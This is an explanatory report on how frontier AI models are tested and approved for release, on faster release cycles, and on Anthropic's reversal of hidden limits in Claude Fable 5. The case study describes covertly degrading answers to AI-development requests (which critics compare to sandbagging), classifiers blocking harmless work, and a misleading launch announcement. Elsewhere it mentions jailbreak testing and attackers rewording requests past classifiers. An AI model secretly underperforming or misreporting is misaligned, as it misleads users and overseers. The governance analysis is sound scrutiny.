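# Faster AI model releases and governance: what launches reversed within days show

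## What has to happen before a frontier model is released?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, built by a handful of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each company runs a series of checks on a new model before general availability, meaning release to all customers rather than selected partners or testers. Staff measure what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Outside organisations repeat some of these tests or add their own. Specialists write a risk assessment, executives approve the launch, and the company publishes an account of the tests. The companies wrote most of the rules for this process themselves, although laws in California and the European Union now refer to those rules.

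Anthropic launched a model called Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Thursday it had reversed its policy on requests for help with building frontier language models, and by Friday the model was offline. Anthropic had tested the model extensively, and its *System Card* (2026) for the launch runs to more than 300 pages. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A launch can be reversed within a week even after extensive testing, so anyone who blames the pace of releases has to find out which check failed.

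### The companies' own rules

Most of the checks come from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before release. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve that had done so by December 2025. The frameworks all work in much the same way. The developer names a capability that could lead to mass harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, tests new models against the threshold, and adds safeguards if a model has reached it.

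Version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was in force when Fable 5 launched; version 3.4 followed on 8 July 2026. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take but will not promise to take alone. Every three to six months, Anthropic reviews the risk from all its public models together in a Risk Report. It must do a separate risk analysis for an individual launch only if the new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

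OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches the threshold OpenAI calls High needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs them while it is still in development. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it announced a separate document on Californian and European rules.

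Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which sets Critical Capability Levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe.

It is doubtful how far any of this binds a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores rate the frameworks' wording, not the companies' conduct, and some may be out of date because Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks. The underlying criticism is less dated.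 At important points, companies tend to write that they "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation.

That vagueness matters most at a launch gate, a check whose failure should stop or delay a release. Many of the checks below are thorough but are not gates.

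### From final snapshot to launch

Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called snapshots, and the company releases the final one. The developer's own staff run most of the capability tests, which start on earlier snapshots and continue on the final one. Anthropic measured Fable 5's underlying abilities by testing Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but fewer safeguards, and is available only to vetted partners. In one trial on novel chemical agents, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with the internet alone, and outside experts graded the results. Many such tests need a version of the model that does not refuse requests, since a refusal would hide the ability being tested. OpenAI also tests with refusals almost entirely removed, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get the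 model to do. OpenAI's staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A high score determines which safeguards the launch needs, but does not by itself stop the launch.

The main new safeguard for Fable 5 was the safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that detects requests or answers in a restricted area and triggers a block or a fallback. A fallback sends the flagged request to a less capable model, in this case Claude Opus 4.8, instead of the one the user chose. Anthropic (2026) describes plans from 2024 for classifiers that read the user's prompt and others that rescore the answer as each fragment of text appears.

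Developers test a safeguard by attacking it. Anthropic's own red team (staff who play the adversary), participants in a bug bounty and outside organisations all looked for a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. Classifiers can also block harmless work, and Anthropic knowingly launched with this problem. It put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and left better precision for after the launch. The schedule plainly shaped the safeguard, although the result was more harmless work blocked for legitimate users, not weaker protection against misuse. On paper, this step can block a release. Under OpenAI's rules, staff describe the safeguards and their efficacy in a Safeguards Report, and a model at the High threshold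 may not ship until those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Outside testers work at the developer's invitation. Two of the most important are government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce and the UK AI Security Institute in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both examine frontier models for security risks such as help with cyberattacks. The British institute tested the new Claude model's cyber capability, the strength of its cyber safeguards, and its alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend. METR tested whether the model could automate AI research and reached conclusions consistent with the company's. Anthropic uses outsiders' findings as evidence in its risk judgement and launch decision. OpenAI seeks outside testing when it deems that a launch warrants it and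 good testers are available, and Google "may engage" outsiders where appropriate. A tester who finds something alarming can therefore delay a launch only by persuading the company, unless a government uses its own powers to intervene.

Someone then has to judge the results. At Anthropic, specialists draft the analysis, colleagues criticise it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the policy, decides how the model changes the latest Risk Report. Some judgements are close. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but conceded that this was much less clear than with earlier models and added biology classifiers to Fable 5 anyway. Judgements can also be made quickly. Within days of the evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then still unreleased,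 and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next morning, 7 August. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the evidence to more urgent work on safeguards at every stage of training, so these judgements can affect development well before a launch is near.

The verdicts mostly lack a fixed standard. In ordinary risk management, an organisation should decide in advance how much risk it will accept, but every company that Stelling and colleagues scored got less than 25% on defining this. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find more generally that emerging safety practice in frontier AI is often inconsistent with established risk management.

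Executive sign-off is the stage at which a launch can be stopped. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions and, together with the chief executive, approves each Risk Report and the deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside management, are informed afterwards. They must give explicit approval only if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. Leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. Google holds back a model that has reached one of its levels until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but does not name the function.

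The system card comes out around the time of the launch. Anthropic commits to publishing one with each major release. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major deployments but sets no deadline. The card is a weak check on release because executives have already made the decision it describes.

Launch announcements get even less scrutiny under the frameworks, which deal with catastrophic harm. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Failing to tell customers openly about a restriction falls far below that threshold, so a launch can meet every requirement in a framework and still include a decision that the company regrets within days.

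Monitoring starts once customers have the model. Slower classifiers check past conversations, bounty hunters report jailbreaks, and staff fix the problems they can. These findings can lead a company to reconsider the release. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. Google reviews a safety case (the structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable) again if it changes materially.

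### Three kinds of reversal

A reversal occurs when a developer, by choice or under orders, withdraws or replaces a decision it made for a launch soon after that launch. The developer may change a disclosure or policy by rewriting a published statement or a rule about what customers may do. It may change the model's behaviour, for example by restoring an earlier version or retraining the model because its answers turned out badly. Or it may remove access for people who could use the model on launch day.

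Different kinds of reversal point to different checks. A reversed policy raises questions about whoever reviewed the launch terms. Reversed behaviour raises questions about the capability and safeguard tests. Reversed access raises questions about the risk judgement and the sign-off, or about a government that disagreed with both. One case can involve more than one kind of reversal. On the Thursday after Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic changed both its published description of a safeguard and what the safeguard did with a flagged request.

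### When governance has become weaker

A reversal does not prove that governance failed. It may mean that monitoring caught a mistake within days, and a badly governed launch may never attract a reversal at all. Something checkable has to stand in for the impression that a company was careless. Any of the following would count as weaker governance:

- The developer skipped a gate, launching without a test or an approval that its framework required at that point. Permitted exceptions do not count: Google may forgo its full assessment for a release to a few trusted testers, provided that its governance function accepts the risk.
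- Staff shortened a test, with less time, fewer people or cruder methods than they gave a comparable earlier model. Deadlines are a poor guide to this. In 2024 Anthropic reported finishing a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, said that the delay had improved them, and extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work.
- Executives overrode a finding without recording a reason. OpenAI's leadership is free to reject its advisory group's recommendation, and a rejection with reasons on file would pass this test even if outsiders thought it unwise.
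- A disclosure was late or misleading. The launch date and the system card's change log are the places to look, though not every correction is damning. Sixteen days after Fable 5's launch Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" in its summary of alignment risk, an error that had made the model look slightly more dangerous than the company believed.

A company can meet its own framework more easily by rewriting it to demand less, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. The defence of such rewrites is that an unkept promise is worse than a modest one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes this view, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. That seems right about honesty, but being honest about a lower standard does not make it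 equal to the higher one. Assessing a launch therefore requires comparing it with the rules in force that day and checking how those rules differ from the ones they replaced.

### Release interval and pre-launch window

"Faster releases" can mean a shorter release interval, the time between a laboratory's major model launches, or a shorter pre-launch window, the time between a model's final version and its launch. Only the window limits what anyone can learn about the model that customers will get, because that is when staff can test that exact version. Suppose a laboratory launches every twelve weeks and tests the final version for four of them. If it sets up a second development team with its own testers, it can launch every six weeks and still test each model for four. Another laboratory might release only once a year but launch five days after training ends.

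When the same testers work on every launch, more frequent releases still leave them less time to test each model. OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in 2025, noting that it was releasing better models more often than ever. It responded by running automated tests on every covered model and reserving slower work, such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, for periodic checks on whether the automated tests were still reliable. Google reserves its full assessment for a new model's first external release and for later versions that are meaningfully more capable.

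Laboratories can also start testing before a model is final. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and weapons trials on an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5, and used the final one for its automated tests on novel biological weapons and a 16-hour exercise with biologists. Starting early lets trials with human participants run longer than the window before release would allow, but the model they test then differs slightly from the one released. Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities, though it did not compare them directly.

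## How much faster are labs releasing models?

Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, OpenAI's median release interval fell by half, from 98 days to 49. Anthropic's fell much less, from 65.5 days to 56. Google's intervals also shortened, but it launched too few major models for a median to mean much. These numbers depend on which launches count as major.

### Counting the launches

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This section counts a launch as major if the model had a new version number and scored above the company's previous best on this index or less than one point below it. This rule excludes small models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, as well as the mid-size Claude Sonnet 4.6. The one-point margin keeps Gemini 3.5 Flash, which almost matched Google's best, and GPT-5.1,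 which scored 0.16 points below GPT-5, a difference far smaller than the index's margin of error. The count also excludes OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computing on each answer, and models open only to selected partners.

Epoch's dated list ends in June 2026, so the medians do too. The later rows are not a complete list. Their dates come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's *Announcements*, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements.

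| Company | Model | Launch | Days since previous major launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | start |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
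| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | – |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | – |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | start |
| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
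| | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | – |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | start |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 89 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | – |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | 10, 12 and 18 November 2026 | – |

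Each gap between launches counts toward the year of the later launch. Anthropic's median gap fell from 65.5 days in 2025 (55, 56, 75 and 87) to 56 days in 2026 (12, 42, 70 and 73). OpenAI's fell from 98 days (28, 98 and 113) to 49 (28, 49 and 56) over the same period. Google had a single gap of 238 days in 2025 (232 if Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 31 March, the date in Epoch AI's table of leading models) and a median gap of 91 days in 2026.

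With so few gaps between releases, one launch can change a median substantially. Leaving out GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model, raises OpenAI's 2026 median to 66.5 days. Google revised Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 without changing the version number. Counting that revision splits the 238-day gap into gaps of 72 and 166 days and changes the 2025 median to 119 days.

Counting every new model, including small and specialised ones, changes the results more. Anthropic's median gap between releases then falls from 55 days in 2025 to 31.5 in the first half of 2026, with the last release counted being the mid-size model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) on 30 June. OpenAI's median hardly changes, because it released so many small and specialised models in 2025 that it was already averaging about one release every five weeks. OpenAI therefore sped up most if only the labs'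 best models are counted, but Anthropic did if all models are.

The pace did not slow after June. Anthropic made four launches in the 153 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, an average of one every 38 days, although it is unclear whether all four would pass the index test. In November, all three companies released new flagship models within ten days.

### Shorter leads, and steps of different sizes

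Models now lead for much shorter periods, a sign of competition between the companies. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days from March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models took the top spot between the end of GPT-4's lead and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, however small, so some of these changes fall within the index's margin of error. A stricter test would lengthen several of the leads, but even then, year-long leads appear to be over.

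More frequent launches don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can spread the same progress over more launches. Epoch AI finds that the top score across all companies has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's launches partly fit this explanation. Its score rose 2.2 points per major launch from o3 to GPT-5.2, and 1.6 points per major launch from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

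Anthropic's average gain per launch, by contrast, grew from 1.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 to 2.8 points between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5. Its yearly gain rose from about 10 points to about 21. Single scores are uncertain by several points, so these rates are rough. But they suggest that Anthropic's testers faced larger jumps in capability at slightly shorter intervals, which is harder for governance than a stream of minor updates.

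### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR, an evaluator with inside access, reached a similar figure. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and saw data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

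The main estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, is that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where models may improve faster than they do elsewhere, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

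METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this acceleration by scaling up training compute faster. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

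Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. The direction of the estimate seems fairly secure, but the factor of two is much less certain.

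Unreleased models explain some of the difference from Epoch's steady line. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can still see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading is hard to defend given that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company can therefore train models faster than it releases them, so its release dates are a poor guide to how much new capability its staff already have to assess.

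### How long do testers get?

Labs announce when they launch a model, but mostly don't disclose how long they tested it beforehand. The best-known account of testing time is the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published in April 2025. Staff and outside groups told the newspaper that they now had days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, down from months. One person who tested GPT-4 before its 2023 launch recalled having six months, and said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Former staff also complained that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released.

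OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the released ones. Both sides agreed that testing took less time but disagreed about whether it had got worse. The newspaper's sources were mostly anonymous, and the experience of a tester who had a few days with one model may not be typical of the whole process.

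There appears to be no comparable figure for 2026, so it is impossible to tell whether the testing window has kept shrinking. Anthropic described its safety testing of Fable 5.2 as extensive, but Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* gives no number of days for either company staff or outside testers. Anthropic has been more open about which versions were tested, as with Mythos 5. An outside tester's result is hard to interpret without knowing both how long the tester had and which version it tested. "Extensive" testing could mean a week with the final snapshot or a month with an early one, and these are different kinds of evidence.

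Reviews that run outside the window have clearer dates, and they are slow. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions. METR published this review on 8 May, 92 days after the launch of Opus 4.6. By then Opus 4.7 had been on sale for three weeks, and Opus 4.8 launched less than three weeks later. METR's later assessment took eleven weeks on site, during which Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

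Neither review had to be finished before launch, so neither was formally late. However, a careful outside study now takes longer than Anthropic's typical interval between releases, even when the company cooperates. The study's criticisms can still improve the next risk report, but they can rarely affect the release of the model that customers were using when the study began.

### Why the companies hurry

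Rivals' launches are the most visible pressure to release quickly. A lead of about seven weeks gives a company little time to sell the best model on the market, and a delay can use up most of that time. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* describes OpenAI, Google and Meta as rapidly releasing models to attract developers and business customers. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American developers usually trail one another by a few months at most and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months.

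In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. With growth that fast, postponing a launch or losing a customer to a rival costs more each year.

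Anthropic's stock-market listing added another deadline. The company launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, began presenting its shares to investors the next day, and started trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion. Anthropic had an obvious motive to have a new flagship ready by then, but the timing does not prove that anyone cut a test short. Investors also do not always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

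AI tools may add a different kind of pressure by speeding up development more than review. Epoch AI found one sign of faster development in the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Reviewers also use AI. METR spent most of its free tokens on data analysis, but it still needed interviews, and its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information. Trials with human participants and negotiations over redactions are also hard to delegate to a model. METR measured the speed of development but not of review, so the size of any gap is unknown.

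## Why did Anthropic reverse the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden restriction that made its answers worse when users asked for help building a frontier language model. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card on launch day, Tuesday 9 June 2026. By late Wednesday evening, after researchers protested that they could no longer trust the model's answers, it had apologised and promised to make the limits visible, though it did not lift them.

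### What Anthropic disclosed, and where

Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but several readers had copied it. Willison (2026) quoted the central part in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The limits covered requests aimed at frontier language-model development. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's first and largest phase of training), infrastructure for spreading training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

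Anthropic named three possible ways of weakening the answers. Prompt modification changes the user's request before the model processes it, for instance by adding instructions. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it computes an answer, which pushes the answer in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small set of weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Anthropic did not specify which requests would get which treatment. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, also quotes Anthropic's promise that Claude would "still respond helpfully", which is hard to square with deliberately making its help less effective.

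Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* pointed out that the passage was on page 13 of 319. The launch announcement left it out. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quotes the announcement's section on safeguards in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. In that section, Anthropic described new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and promised to tell users whenever one of them triggered a fallback.

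Anthropic added that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The second claim was wrong for users affected by the hidden limits. Their requests triggered no fallback, so their sessions counted among the 95%, yet they got weaker help than Mythos 5 would have given. These users were a tiny minority, and the system card did contain the truth, but a customer who read only the announcement would have concluded that every new limit came with a notice. Of the signs of weaker governance set out earlier, a misleading disclosure fits this launch best, and the fault lies more in the announcement than in the card.

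### From launch to apology

Readers quickly found the passage about the hidden limits. Someone posted Anthropic's system card to the discussion site Hacker News at 4:58 p.m. on launch day (in an unstated time zone), and by 5:50 p.m. a commenter had quoted the passage. The Decoder's launch report, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, also described the limits. A major backlash was building on social media within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

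Anthropic had prepared for a different complaint, that the safeguards would block harmless requests. Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, discussed this in a launch-day interview with Fortune but did not discuss the research limits.

Anthropic announced the reversal on Wednesday 10 June, late in the evening according to Understanding AI. Goldman's article is timestamped 1:43 p.m. Eastern but already includes the apology, so Fortune probably updated it during the day. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, credits WIRED with breaking the story and reproduces a longer statement from Anthropic's developer account. In it, Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week" and that one option for software developers would follow a few days later. Anthropic published the corrected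 system card on Thursday. A government order took the model offline on Friday, so few customers can have used the new version for long.

### Why restrict the help, and why hide it?

Anthropic imposed the restriction because of a concern it had raised before the launch, in its February 2026 risk report. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it admitted in the system card that it was unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic wanted a technical barrier against companies willing to break them.

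Anthropic also cited national security after the protests. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that America and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. The spokesperson said the safeguards would keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to close the gap, for example by optimising their own chips. The passage on page 13 had not mentioned adversaries, so critics first encountered the policy without this reason. The reason could still be true, since terms of service cannot restrain rivals such as Chinese developers.

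Anthropic said it chose invisible limits because they let it "ship quickly with very few false positives", and that robust visible ones would have taken longer. A visible safeguard shows an attacker whether it has caught a request, so the attacker can keep rewording the request until it gets through. To withstand this, the classifier has to cover a wide range of requests, which means it blocks more harmless work. An invisible safeguard gives the attacker no such feedback, so it can be narrower.

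Secrecy might not have worked well against a serious rival. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argued that Chinese developers would need only a few hours to learn the pattern and would then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. The few hours are a guess, but a well-funded laboratory could compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models on the same tasks. A lone academic has much less time and money to do this, so the secrecy could have misled the people Anthropic was least worried about for longer than the people it wanted to stop.

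### What the critics objected to

Some critics opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast.ai, argued on X that Anthropic was letting the leading laboratory use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried. In his view, this both advances the frontier and concentrates power.

He proposed the opposite rule, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes: the lab with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else should have access to it. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that people working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

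Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "shockingly hostile". He also feared it would hurt the credibility of AI safety by supporting the claim that labs use safety talk to justify monopoly. Lambert likewise thought the policy had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety.

The restriction has a reasonable defence. Many companies forbid customers to use their products to build rival ones, and thezvi considers this legitimate whether the motive is safety, competition or both. Neyshabur's examples also go beyond the policy, which targeted building frontier models, not medical research that uses AI. But Anthropic had hidden the boundary, so medical researchers could not check whether the restriction applied to their requests.

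Some people who could accept the restriction still objected to its secrecy. Lambert found the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He called losing access without being told "appalling" and described a model that secretly becomes less intelligent as "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in the other areas. Anthropic adopted that solution the next day.

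In Anthropic's defence, thezvi notes that every AI company inhibits some of its models' answers in ways users cannot see. But companies do this largely through training, and every user and tester can measure the effects. Anthropic's hidden limits applied only to selected requests, using criteria that nobody outside the company could inspect.

The hidden limits damaged trust in many more requests than they affected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that an AI researcher could never know whether a given request had triggered them. A poor answer might be an ordinary mistake or deliberate underperformance, which safety researchers call sandbagging. Thezvi illustrates the harm with hypothetical numbers. If the limits affect 0.03% of requests but leave people worried about 3%, the worry does more harm than visibly downgrading 0.3% of requests would. This argument seems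 decisive to me because Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, even if accurate, could not reassure anyone who did not know whether their own requests were affected.

 

Outside evaluations face the same difficulty. Understanding AI reports fears that the limits would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Testers can account for fallbacks they can see, but if the limits are hidden, they see only a lower score and may conclude that the model is less capable than it is. METR's test of AI research ability before the launch probably avoided this problem because it used a snapshot of Mythos 5, but anyone who tested Fable 5 after the launch could not rule out that hidden limits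 had lowered its score.

### What the reversal changed

The reversal resolved the complaint about secrecy. Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to the latest Opus model and show the user which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have an Opus model answer instead.

Anthropic kept the restriction, so Howard, Neyshabur and Willison did not get what they wanted. Legitimate users may even have been worse off, because Anthropic warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers, a problem it had hoped to avoid by hiding the limits. When it launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives no such figure for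 language-model development.

In a note added to his essay on 11 June, Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the trust that Anthropic had broken. Thezvi considered the matter mostly solved. Users can see each fallback but still cannot verify that no hidden limit is operating alongside it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes that companies should offer guarantees about what happens when a model is running, and take them as seriously as their published descriptions of how they train it to behave.

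### What the changelog adds

Anthropic recorded the change at the front of the corrected system card, and the entries give more detail about the hidden limits than its apology did. Section 1.5 now describes the visible fallback instead of the hidden limits. Anthropic also replaced its estimate of 0.03% of traffic with an assurance that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research, but gave no number that anyone could later check.

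Anthropic also changed Section 2.4.3.1, which assesses the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. The section counts the limits as a safeguard, because rivals have less reason to rely on a model that gives them less help. The first version had a footnote about the alignment of models under the hidden limits, which Anthropic removed as no longer relevant. The changelog does not include the footnote's wording, but someone at Anthropic had evidently considered, before the launch, what secretly weakened answers meant for claims about the model's alignment.

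Section 7.6 contains the most detailed evidence about how Anthropic developed the limits, and still includes its account of the original ones. The section covers model welfare, which concerns the possibility that a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally. Early prototypes made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning, and staff saw signs of apparent distress. They then tracked distress through the model's behaviour and internal activity, and found no increase with the launched version. They also gave Claude models internal documents about the limits and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic reports that it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 prefers the visible version but still has some concerns about it.

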